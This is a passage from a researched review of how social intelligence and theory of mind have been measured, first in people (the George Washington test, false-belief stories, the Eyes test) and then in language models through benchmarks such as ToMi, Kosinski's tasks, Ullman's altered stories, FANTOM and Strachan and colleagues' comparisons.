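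Keating also found that the social tests predicted how well people functioned socially no better than the academic tests did. How much this counts against the social tests depends on the outcome measure, which reviewers describe differently. Weis and Süß call it peer report. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, identify it as the Social Maturity Index, which Harrison Gough derived from the California Psychological Inventory. People fill in that inventory about themselves, so the measure was almost certainly self-report. Tests with right and wrong answers often agree poorly with self-descriptions, as Riggio and colleagues later found. Keating's finding is therefore weak evidence about how people treat others. The correlations among the tests are much stronger evidence because they do not depend on the outcome measure.

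Martin Ford and Marie Tisak (1983) came to the opposite conclusion with different measures. They had judges rate how more than 600 students behaved in an interview, including how effectively each student spoke and how appropriately they responded to the interviewer. They also collected ratings from the students and from people who knew them. The social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic intelligence, and they formed a separate factor.

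In the same study, the other social measures explained 18 per cent of the variance in interview behaviour, compared with 13 per cent for the academic tests. These percentages correspond to correlations of about .42 and .36, so the social measures predicted only slightly better.

Kang and colleagues object that studies like this one confused trait with method. Ford and Tisak measured academic intelligence with tests and social intelligence with ratings, so the two factors might separate tests from ratings rather than one ability from the other. Brown and Anthony (1990) showed that this can happen. They collected self-ratings and peer ratings of both social behaviour and personality, and a measure of general intellectual performance. They found one factor for academic intelligence, one for peer ratings and one for self-ratings. Both rating factors combined social behaviour with personality.

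The objection weakens Ford and Tisak's result but does not refute it. The judge watching an interview and the student filling in a form used the same rating format, but they were different people with different information, so their agreement suggests that the ratings captured something about the student. That trait could still have been confidence or a pleasant manner, which would impress a judge and raise a self-rating without any special insight into people.

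### Playing a doctor and a supervisor

Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward (1984) moved closer to Thorndike's idea that social intelligence appears when someone has a real person to respond to. Participants played a doctor interviewing a patient. Their performance had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of these were negative, meaning that people with higher academic scores tended to do worse.

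Weis and Süß point out that a separate ability should produce low correlations, but that negative correlations make it hard to call that ability an intelligence. They also doubt how far results from interviews apply to other situations. Someone may question a patient skilfully and still handle a quarrel with a neighbour badly.

Lawrence Stricker tried to give every test-taker the same situation by filming one side of a conversation. In his test, introduced in *Interpersonal Competence Instrument* (Stricker, 1980), the test-taker watches video scenes of employees speaking to their supervisor and replies aloud as the supervisor. Raters later score the recorded replies for effectiveness and originality. In another part of the test, the test-taker writes down what is going on in each scene and is scored for accuracy.

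This design allows a comparison of understanding and conduct in the same scenes. In *Interpersonal Competence, Social Intelligence, and General Ability*, Stricker (1983) gave the test to college students along with many other measures. The factor analysis produced no social intelligence factor. Its five factors were general ability, age, sex, halo (the tendency to rate someone well or badly on everything) and distance from the video screen. The accuracy score was the main marker of general ability. The effectiveness score for the spoken replies did not load on any factor, and Stricker concluded that nobody could determine what it measured.

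Unlike scores on the George Washington test, scores for the spoken replies had low correlations with general intelligence, so they were not a second measure of it. But random scores would also have low correlations with intelligence, so this result is useful evidence only if the scores also correlate with something social.

Stricker and Rock (1990) used the video test again and got a similar result. Their measures of social performance correlated between −.08 and .37 with one another. The written accuracy score correlated .30 with verbal intelligence, even though the scenes were on video. In the same study, a test that used spoken remarks correlated .39 with verbal ability and .00 with numerical ability, while one that used silent video of faces correlated only .10 with verbal ability and .03 with numerical ability. Language seems to have affected scores even when test takers did not have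 to read.

### Wong and colleagues' attempt to separate trait from method

In 1995 Wong and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's remedy, which is to measure each trait by several methods. They added confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state in advance which scores should reflect which factors and then check how closely that model reproduces the actual correlations. The model treats each score as the sum of three parts:

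score = contribution of the trait + contribution of the method + error

Their first study measured academic intelligence, social perception and effective social behaviour in 134 participants. They tested social perception with words (the George Washington subtest on the mental states behind remarks) and with pictures (Expression Grouping). To measure effective social behaviour, they filmed a first meeting between a man and a woman and had observers rate what each person said and did. The model included these three traits and four method factors, for verbal tests, nonverbal tests, self-reports and reports by others.

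In the model that controlled for these methods, social perception correlated .67 with academic intelligence (45 per cent shared variance) and .54 with effective social behaviour (29 per cent).

The correlation of .54 between social perception and social behavior is respectable, since people who read others well may still be shy or unkind. The pattern is a warning because social perception correlated more strongly with what intelligence tests measure than with social behavior. A hotel that chose receptionists by their social perception would learn more about how they would do on an intelligence test than about how they would treat guests. This can't be attributed to the use of written questions, because the model was designed to remove the effects of test method.

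Some of the .54 correlation may also reflect academic intelligence, which could help people answer the questions and keep a conversation going. If academic intelligence correlated .40 with effective behaviour, holding it constant would reduce the .54 to .40. If it correlated .60, only .23 would remain, or about 5 per cent shared variance.

The exact figures warrant caution, however, because the verbal and pictorial tests of social perception correlated only .06 with each other. A factor that combines two nearly unrelated tests is hard to interpret, and so are its correlations with anything else.

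Wong and colleagues had more success in their second study, with 227 people. Social insight and knowledge of social rules each formed a factor related to academic intelligence but distinct from it. Social perception was again a problem, because the model could not separate it from social insight.

Kang and colleagues, two of whom worked on this research, conclude from these and similar studies that social and academic intelligence can be told apart. Their best evidence is that models with a single factor for all social and academic measures did not fit the data in any of three studies. But a single factor implies that the two abilities correlate perfectly, so rejecting it shows only that the correlation is below 1. It could still be high enough to make a social score mostly redundant. Across this group's studies, correlations between social abilities ranged from .30 to .63, while those between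 social and academic abilities ranged from .13 to .79.

Researchers also named the abilities inconsistently. Wong and colleagues used Expression Grouping and Social Translations to measure social perception. Two years later, Jones and Day (1997) used the same two tests to measure social knowledge, which they could not separate from academic problem solving. A reader comparing only the factor names would think the two studies had examined different abilities.

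### Why the form of the test mattered

Jones and Day did separate one social ability from academic problem solving. They showed people short videos or written descriptions of ambiguous social situations and asked for every interpretation they could think of. Lee and colleagues (2002) used the same tasks and found that the video and written versions correlated .41 with each other and .24 to .35 with tests of general creativity. The higher correlation between the two versions is consistent with a separate ability. However, the score depended on the number and variety of interpretations, and someone who thinks of many may be no better at finding the correct one.

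Unlike a typical intelligence test, Ford and Tisak's interview had no fixed options and no single right answer. The students could choose their own words, and talking to someone was familiar. This fits Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer's argument that structured and unfamiliar tasks draw more on academic ability. Social Translations is structured because it offers three fixed answers, and unfamiliar because it asks people to move a remark from one relationship to another, which they rarely do in ordinary life.

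The structure of the tests cannot fully explain why scores correlated with general ability. In Stricker's test, people described the scenes in their own words, yet their accuracy scores still correlated with it. Describing a scene accurately in writing is itself an academic skill, so having to answer in writing may have mattered as much as the number of options.

Weis and Süß conclude that the evidence for a distinct social intelligence varies greatly with the method of measurement. Studies that used self-reports or ratings of behaviour tended to find one. For instance, scores on self-report questionnaires such as Herbert Marlowe's barely correlated with scores on academic tests. Studies that used written tests usually did not find a distinct ability, and those that used pictures had mixed results.

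Nonverbal tests often correlated less with intelligence, but they also correlated poorly with one another. Barnes and Sternberg (1989) showed people photographs of a man and a woman and asked whether they were a real couple or strangers. The question had a factual answer, which was an advance on relying on experts' judgment. Scores correlated only .08 to .14 with academic tests and .21 to .41 with self-reported social competence. But they correlated just .14 with the similar task of judging from a photograph which of two people was the other's supervisor. The couples test had a reliability of .34, and the study had only 40 participants, so low correlations were likely whatever the test measured.

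Using video did not solve this problem. Davies, Stankov and Roberts (1998) compared a test of judging filmed social scenes with a test of recognizing emotions in faces. Both seem to require judging people with little help from words, but their scores correlated at −.09.

Weis later surveyed 47 tests and subtests of social intelligence and related abilities, 23 of which used written material. Only five of the 47 agreed more closely with measures of the same kind of ability than with measures of other things. Three of the five used pictures or video. The other two described situations in writing. One asked people to judge ways of handling the situations, and the other tested whether people understood the emotions involved.

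Weis and Süß also ran their own study with written, pictorial and video tests. Their model separated three social abilities (understanding, memory and knowledge) from one another once it included a factor for written material. It also separated them from academic intelligence. This is some of the best evidence of the period for distinct social abilities, because it came from tests with right and wrong answers rather than self-reports.

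Yet correlations between individual tests depended partly on format. The reported correlations among the four tests meant to measure social understanding ranged from .06 to .22. Social Translations, one of the four, correlated more strongly (.36) with a test of managers' practical knowledge, which was meant to measure a different ability but, like Social Translations, was a written test.

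## Theory-of-mind tests in people and their own validity record

Developmental psychologists built theory-of-mind tests largely apart from the research on social intelligence, to learn when children come to understand beliefs or how autistic people differ from others. A test can help answer such questions even if it cannot rank healthy adults. Researchers later used the same tests to rank adults, and AI researchers borrowed many of their benchmark tasks from these tests.

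### From a chimpanzee to photographs of eyes

In 1978 Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videos of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, and gave her photographs to choose from. She usually chose the one that showed a solution. She may have worked out what the person wanted, or she may have picked what she would have done herself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators suggested a test in which the other individual believes something false, because the two explanations then predict different answers. Wimmer and Perner turned this into a story for children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tried their own version with autistic children in 1985.

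Most children pass such stories by about age six, so researchers needed harder tests for anyone older. In 1985, Perner and Wimmer added a second layer of belief, creating what psychologists call a second-order task. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* describes a version in which a boy sees his mother move something he had put away, but she does not know that he saw. Test-takers must say where she thinks he will look.

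In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories (1994), the test-taker explains why a character said something, such as a white lie or a double bluff. In the faux pas test, which Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1999, a character might tell a friend that they dislike the friend's new curtains, and the test-taker must spot and explain the awkward remark. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, revised in 2001, has 36 photographs of people's eyes, and for each one the test-taker picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

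The table gives average scores for adults without psychiatric or neurological conditions, taken from *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024), a review of 273 studies.

| Test | Material | Form of answer | Average adult score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | Stories or cartoons | Choice or own words | 91% |
| Second-order false belief | Stories or cartoons | Choice or own words | 73% |
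| Strange Stories | Stories | Own words | 87% |
| Faux pas | Stories | Own words | 86% |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Photographs | One of four words | 72% |

The George Washington test, from the 1920s, had a subtest on the mental states behind remarks, which the Strange Stories resemble, and one on the mental states in faces, which the Eyes test resembles. The old questions about verbal ability and the answer key therefore apply to these newer tests too.

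### Bloom and German's two arguments

In 2000 Paul Bloom and Tim German argued against using the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind, partly because passing it takes other abilities. In an experiment by Leslie and Polizzi (1998), which Navarro (2022) describes in *What is theory of mind?*, four-year-olds did worse when the character wanted to avoid the object's location instead of reaching it, even though the character still had a single false belief about a single location. Carlson and Moses (2001) found that preschoolers who were better at holding back an impulsive response also did better on theory-of-mind tasks, even after the researchers controlled for age, verbal ability and family size. A child who points to the wrong box may therefore understand what Sally believes but fail to suppress the more obvious answer.

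They also argued that theory of mind involves more than passing this task. For example, infants aged 9 to 18 months become more impatient with an adult who refuses to hand over a toy than with one who tries and cannot. The infants seem to distinguish two intentions, years before they could pass a false-belief test. Under Premack and Woodruff's definition, which covers mental states of all kinds, this counts as some theory of mind.

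Together, these arguments make it hard to interpret a child's failure on the task. Bloom and German suggested that autistic children fail because they cannot acquire a theory of mind, while other children fail because of the task's demands or because they do not yet understand false belief. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, object that this explains the same wrong answer differently depending on who gave it.

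Many researchers kept treating the Sally–Anne task as decisive. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe how passing it came to mean being able to attribute false beliefs, which in turn came to mean having a theory of mind. AI researchers adopted both the task and this interpretation of it.

### Which tests require an inference about someone's mind

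In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) concluded that most classic theory-of-mind tests do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarizes their two criteria for an adequate task, which are that the test-taker must attribute a mental state to someone and must keep it separate from their own. They judged false-belief tasks adequate because Sally's belief differs from the child's.

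The Eyes test meets these criteria less well. Someone could learn that wide eyes go with the word "terrified" much as they learn that dark clouds go with rain, and the task doesn't require them to distinguish the other person's state from their own. The faux pas story meets the criteria only partly. A reader may know from etiquette alone that criticizing a friend's new curtains is rude, but explaining what the speaker was thinking takes more than knowing etiquette.

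Quesque and Rossetti's conclusion depends on how strictly one defines theory of mind. Under a broad definition, calling a stranger terrified counts as theory of mind, because terror is a mental state. But a broad definition also covers more varied abilities, so there is less reason to expect one test to represent them all.

A good control condition can settle some of this. In the director task, a figure stands behind a set of shelves, some of which are hidden from the figure's side, and asks for "the small cup". The participant has to ignore a smaller cup that the figure cannot see. In Navarro's study, adults chose correctly 59 per cent of the time when there was such a competing object and 94 per cent when there was not. In a version without the figure, people have to ignore objects on a red background. Someone who does equally badly on both versions probably has trouble with following the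 rule rather than with taking another person's view.

### How weakly the tests agree

If theory-of-mind tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The correlations between tests were minimal at every age. Scores on all the tests varied widely, so the low correlations were not due to everyone scoring near the maximum. A factor analysis of the adults' scores found no clear theory-of-mind factor, and the sample of children was too small for the same analysis.

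Gernsbacher and Yergeau found a similar lack of agreement when they combined 27 samples of people who had taken both the Strange Stories and the Eyes test. The average correlation was .089, which is less than 1 per cent shared variance. Random measurement error explains little of this weak correlation. An Italian validation study of 200 students, *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” test*, estimated the reliability of the Eyes test at only .605. If the Strange Stories had a reliability of .70, correcting for error in both tests would raise the correlation to just .14.

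High scores are a better explanation, at least for adults. When most people get nearly everything right on the Strange Stories, the remaining differences are small and partly accidental. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* pooled 89 children and adults and found a much higher correlation of .42 between the Eyes test and stories about mental states. But the Eyes test also correlated .35 with control stories about physical events, and with so few people, the difference could easily be chance. Much of what the two tests shared seems to have been general skill or maturity, since the adults did better than the children on the Eyes test.

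Yeung and colleagues give a more favourable picture of agreement among adult tests. Of the 93 reported correlations they found between different theory-of-mind measures, 68 per cent were at least .19. That threshold is lenient, because two tests that correlate at .19 share less than 4 per cent of their variance. They also counted the highest correlation when a study reported several for the same pair of tests.

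Navarro went further and compared the tests with measures of intelligence. A sample of 203 American adults took the director task, the Eyes test and a test of spotting hurtful remarks in short stories. They also took three tests of fluid intelligence (solving new problems) and three of crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge). Navarro then compared three models of how the scores might fit together:

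| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| One general factor for all nine tests | Poor fit |
| Two factors, with theory-of-mind tests grouped with fluid intelligence | Close to acceptable |
| Three factors, one of them for theory of mind | Impossible estimates, above 1, for the links between factors |

The three-factor model should have fit the data if theory of mind were a single, distinct ability. Estimates above 1 are a sign that it did not fit, and one likely reason is that the three theory-of-mind tests had too little in common to define a factor. Navarro concluded from these models and further analyses that the tests measure something besides general cognitive ability, but not a single theory of mind. The George Washington test had done worse in Robert Thorndike's 1936 analysis, where its subtests loaded on the same general factor as an intelligence test.

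### Language ability and failed replications

Written and spoken tests of theory of mind also depend on language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite one study in which children's language comprehension predicted nearly half the variance in their false-belief scores, and another in which vocabulary predicted nearly three-quarters. The first figure is close to the highest overlap found between the George Washington test and verbal intelligence (49 per cent). Even the Eyes test requires a large vocabulary, since its options include words such as "aghast". When researchers sorted 395 autistic adults by their performance on a theory-of-mind task, the groups differed reliably only in language skill, not in autistic traits, empathy or anxiety.

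These individual studies show how large the overlap can be, not how large it usually is. Some of the overlap may not be contamination. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) mentions a long-standing hypothesis that children learn to understand minds partly through language. If so, a child with a larger vocabulary might really understand beliefs better. A correlation cannot distinguish this from the effect of a test that is too wordy.

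Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tried to avoid the language problem in 1986 by having children put four pictures in order. In one sequence, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round in surprise. Autistic children did very well on sequences about physical events but poorly on sequences like the girl's, in which a character does not know what has happened. The gap between them and typically developing children was 1.71 standard deviations. The typically developing children got fewer than half of the physical sequences right, although the researchers considered these the simplest.

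Four other teams repeated the experiment. Gernsbacher and Yergeau combined their results and found a gap of only 0.04 standard deviations, with a 99.9 per cent confidence interval from 0.69 in the original direction to 0.61 in the other. The gap on the Strange Stories also shrank, from 1.70 in the early studies to 0.23 in more than a dozen replications. The intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate deficit on the pictures and the stories, but not one as large as originally reported.

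Their case against the original Sally–Anne finding is weaker because they list studies in which autistic children did not differ significantly from other children, rather than combining all the available results. Small studies often miss a real difference.

### The dispute over the Eyes test

Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies, 149 of which used the Eyes test. *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* (Young, 2025) reports that the test exists in at least 39 languages and that the US National Institutes of Mental Health endorsed it as a "current best option" for assessing how well people understand mental states.

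Critics of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, among them the psychologist Wendy Higgins, object first to how its answer key was made. They explain in The Transmitter's *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind* that the test's makers took photographs from magazines and chose a "correct" word and three wrong ones for each, without asking what the people pictured had been feeling. The makers kept an item if at least five of eight judges picked the intended word and no more than two picked the same wrong one. They later checked the items on 225 people, using similar rules.

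Agreement among judges also depends on the options. When a 2019 study let people describe the eyes in their own words, fewer than 10 per cent of answers were close in meaning to the official answer, compared with about 70 per cent correct on the multiple-choice version. This comparison is a little unfair, because it is harder to think of "contemplative" than to recognize it. But only 40 per cent of the free answers matched the official answer even on whether the state was positive, negative or neutral. For one photograph that people rated as positive on average, the options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified". Someone who chooses "distrustful" may be eliminating the others, as a student could on the George Washington test's question about the Harvard caretaker.

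Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested 640 American students in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* and found similar faults. Students who knew the test's vocabulary better scored higher. On a quarter of the items, students rated a wrong option as describing the photograph about as well as the right one. The test's internal consistency was still acceptable, which shows that a test can give fairly consistent scores even when its answer key is doubtful.

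Higgins and colleagues also surveyed 1,461 studies that had used the test and found that 63 per cent reported no evidence in any of six categories of reliability and validity. Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, replied that poor reporting by a test's users does not make the test invalid. They also thought the review gave too much weight to the test's internal structure and too little to how its scores relate to other measures. They called its recommendation to abandon the test unwarranted.

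Murphy and Hall are right that the 63 per cent of studies that report nothing about validity are not evidence either way. However, in their reply, *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes*, Higgins and colleagues (2025) describe Murphy and Hall as defending the test as a measure of emotion recognition. Even if that defence succeeds, it does not show that the test measures reasoning about beliefs and intentions.

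### Tests for children, patients and several abilities

Much of the poor record comes from using tests on people they were not designed for. Yeung and colleagues identified 75 measures that researchers had used to compare healthy adults with one another, but only 26 were designed for that. A false-belief story that nearly every healthy adult passes is useless for ranking them, though it could still identify patients who fail it.

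There is some evidence that the tests distinguish between groups as expected. In Yeung and colleagues' review, 14 of 15 studies of the Eyes test found the expected differences, as did 10 of 11 studies of the Strange Stories. The groups included people with schizophrenia, children and older adults, so these results are compatible with the failed replications in autism. But group differences can be misleading evidence of validity. Some autistic people find eye contact very uncomfortable, which could lower their Eyes scores regardless of their theory of mind. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers use autistic people's low scores to prove that the test is valid, then use the test to prove that autistic people lack theory of mind.

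The evidence is better for children. Yeung and colleagues cite research in which differences in children's scores were stable over time and correlated with social competence. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list many studies that found no significant link with everyday social skills, including one with 398 children, but do not average these with the positive results. Researchers have hardly studied the question in healthy adults. For the eight most popular adult tests, Yeung and colleagues found only nine studies that compared scores with social functioning or outcomes, and four of those supported the test.

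Another defence is that theory of mind has several parts. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a blog reply to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, argues that weak agreement between tests does not undermine them if they measure different parts. Recognizing fear in someone's eyes and working out where Sally will look could be separate skills, and a person might be good at only one.

But separate skills can still be related. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* points out that people explain behaviour with a connected set of ideas. For example, Sally looks in the basket because she wants the marble and believes it is there, since she did not see Anne move it. She will be surprised when it is gone. Someone who understands these connections should do somewhat better on most of the tests, so correlations near zero are a problem even if we should not expect high ones.

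The defence also requires evidence for each part. Tests of false belief should agree with one another more than with tests of emotion recognition, but Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which false-belief tasks did not correlate significantly with one another. Devine and Hughes (2016) found more agreement in children. A single factor could account for the children's answers to both the Strange Stories and a test based on silent film clips, despite the difference in format. Their study did not include tests of other kinds of theory of mind, and Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, report that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is a single ability.

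## The first theory-of-mind claims for language models, 2018–2024

Computer scientists were using false-belief stories to test software several years before chatbots became popular. The stories are short, each question has one right answer, and a program can generate thousands of stories from a template by changing the names and objects. But a system tested on these stories may learn the template instead of anything about beliefs. Much of the research from 2018 to 2024 tried to find and block such shortcuts.

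### Stories written by a program

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) used templates to generate stories about people moving objects. In one, Anne and Sally are in the kitchen and the milk is in the fridge. Anne then moves the milk to the pantry. Sally either sees the move, misses it because she is out of the room, or misses it but comes back after Anne has left. The researchers asked four questions about each version.

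| Question | Sally sees the move | Sally is away | Sally is away, then returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The systems were small neural networks that the researchers trained on similar stories. None met the standard for success, 95 per cent accuracy across the tasks, and irrelevant sentences lowered their scores further. One type of network often answered the question about Anne's belief correctly but failed the question about where Sally will look, which people find easier.

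The table suggests why. If Sally is away during the move, the answer about Anne's belief is "fridge" whether or not Sally returns, but the answer about Sally's belief depends on whether she returns. When the researchers gave the question about Sally the same answer in both versions, making it wrong in one, the network learned it almost perfectly. It seems to have been learning which location went with which kind of story.

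The stories also relied on an unstated rule that anyone who enters a room learns where everything in it is, even inside closed containers. A person who imagines a pantry with a closed door could reasonably say that when Sally returns, she will look in the fridge, but this would be wrong according to the answer key.

In 2019 Le and colleagues released ToMi, a set of more than 1,000 stories. Their program added distracting sentences and varied the order of events to make the story templates harder to exploit. A good average on ToMi could still be misleading, because many of the questions required only memory. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered about 70 per cent of all the questions correctly, but only 46 per cent of those about false beliefs.

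Another test set, SocialIQa, used everyday situations instead of hidden objects. In one question, Robin plays a hero fighting a villain in the school play, and the system must choose how others would feel afterwards. Online workers wrote the questions and answers. People often write wrong answers in a recognizable style, so some of the wrong options were instead taken from correct answers to other questions about the same situation.

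In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) gave both sets to GPT-3, one of the largest language models of the time. It scored 55 per cent on SocialIQa, which has three options per question, and 60 per cent on ToMi, well below people on both. Sap and colleagues doubted that making models larger would be enough. A year later, Shapira and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored 79 per cent on a sample of SocialIQa but only 70 per cent on ToMi.

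### Kosinski's forty tasks

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. A March version reported that GPT-4 solved 95 per cent of 40 false-belief tasks. Kosinski suggested that the ability had developed as a by-product of learning language. Text often describes people who believe different things, so a model that can track their beliefs should be better at predicting the next word.

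Every story in the preprint involved a false belief, so a model could succeed by assuming the character was always wrong. Kosinski added controls for this and gave the study a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, before the journal PNAS published it in late 2024.

Half of the 40 tasks were like the Sally–Anne story. The other half involved a container with a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what is in the bag (correct answer "popcorn") and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found (correct answer "chocolate").

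Each task also had three true-belief controls. In the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or she believes a cousin who tells her what the bag contains. In all three, she should tell her friend that she has found popcorn. Kosinski then repeated all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. This made eight stories, each with two sentences to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly. A model that guessed between the two words would solve one task in 65,536.

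| Model | March 2023 preprint | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Not reported | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks in the final version. Davinci-003 fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories, then to 20 per cent when he added the controls. Some of the second fall occurred because a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent across the 16 completions in a task, a model that got 90 per cent of completions right would solve only about 19 per cent of tasks (.90¹⁶), and one that got 98 per cent right would solve about 72 per cent.

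Kosinski wrote that GPT-4 scored as well as six-year-old children. He acknowledged that studies of children usually use less strict scoring, so the comparison is rough and probably unfair to GPT-4.

He also found that scores on the two kinds of task correlated .98 across the 11 models, and took this as evidence that both depended on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. But most of the models solved few or no tasks of either kind, while GPT-4 solved most of both. Two tests of ordinary reading comprehension might have correlated as highly across the same models.

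The models probably had not memorized these particular stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and according to Kosinski the models' training data ended before September 2021. But that data almost certainly included descriptions of the original experiments. Kosinski argued that memorizing similar stories would not be enough to pass, because a model would have to adapt the memorized answer to each control.

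### A transparent bag

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the preprint within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed one detail of the popcorn story, making the bag out of transparent plastic. In the original story, the label is Sam's only evidence about the contents, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and has no reason to trust the label.

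Ullman tested the same davinci-003 model that had scored 90 per cent in the preprint. Asked to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave the wrong answer, "chocolate", a probability of 95 per cent. When the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, it correctly favoured "popcorn", by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman had first reported that the model got this second sentence wrong too, then traced the error to an accidental double space in the story. Because a double space can change the answer, a single success or failure is not good evidence about the model's abilities.

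Seven other alterations produced errors. In one, Sam cannot read, and in another, she filled the bag and wrote the label herself. Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The model gave "basket" a probability of 99 per cent when asked where Mark thinks the cat is, although Mark had moved it himself. This error cannot come from misunderstanding transparency. However, the story says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which might suggest that someone moved the cat again.

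Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, which is too few to estimate how often a model fails. He added that davinci-003 might not understand what "transparent" means. Similarly, a child from a poor family may fail an intelligence test question because they do not know what a regatta is.

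### Larger sets of altered stories

Shapira and colleagues dealt with the first objection by applying Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's other stories. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner. GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the original stories about moved objects and 83.3 per cent when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0 per cent both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on top of them instead of inside.

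The older davinci-002 scored 66.7 per cent with transparent containers and 71.4 per cent when the object was on top. There were only 73 stories of this type, divided among the original and altered versions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But guessing between two locations would give the right answer about half the time, so GPT-4's score of zero suggests that the familiar plot consistently led it to the wrong answer.

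Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. People rarely write about someone who looks for a thing where it is and finds it, so a model trained on human writing may predict a mistake. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead the chatbots to treat every detail as important, including a label that no longer matters.

The researchers tested 15 models on six sets of questions and found that the models tended to do better on older sets. Newer sets may be harder, because researchers design them to challenge better models. Models are also more likely to have seen the older questions in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that contains one of the six sets.

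Conversations can leave out some of the clues that stories contain, such as a sentence saying Carlos did not see the apple move. For *FANTOM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells the others that her new dog is a golden retriever. The tested model reads the whole conversation and must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The right answer is that Kailey does not know.

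The researchers asked about the same fact in several ways, such as who knows the dog's breed and whether David knows it. If a model answers that Kailey does not know the breed but also lists her among those who do, its first answer is weak evidence that it tracked what she heard. They also wrote wrong answers that shared many words with the conversation, to catch models that only matched words.

On average, the models scored more than 70 percentage points below people. Asking them to reason step by step narrowed the gap but did not close it. Extra training on similar conversations let one model beat people on some types of question, but it still did much worse when it had to answer every type correctly. The human scores came from computer science graduate students who completed only 32 sets of questions, so they are a rough guide to how people in general would do.

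### The same tests for people and models

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B five kinds of test and ran each test 15 times per model. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the total number of human participants to 1,907.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
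|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Above people | Below people | Below people |
| Hints, such as indirect requests | Above people | Similar to people | Below people |
| Strange Stories | Above people | Similar to people | Below people |
| Faux pas | Below people | Far below people | Above people |

To check for contamination, the researchers wrote new versions of the four published tests, with the same logic but different details. GPT-4's scores did not differ significantly between the old and new versions, so it probably had not memorized particular questions. It could still have learned the kinds of plot that these tests use.

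Oddly, the model that was weakest overall did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Lisa insults Jill's curtains without realizing that Jill has just bought them. The models recognized that Jill would be hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not state this. That is literally true, but the answer key requires "no".

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might identify several possibilities but be unable to choose between them, or it might identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it. When they changed the question to whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation. OpenAI trains its models to avoid unsupported statements, which may have made GPT-4 too cautious for this test.

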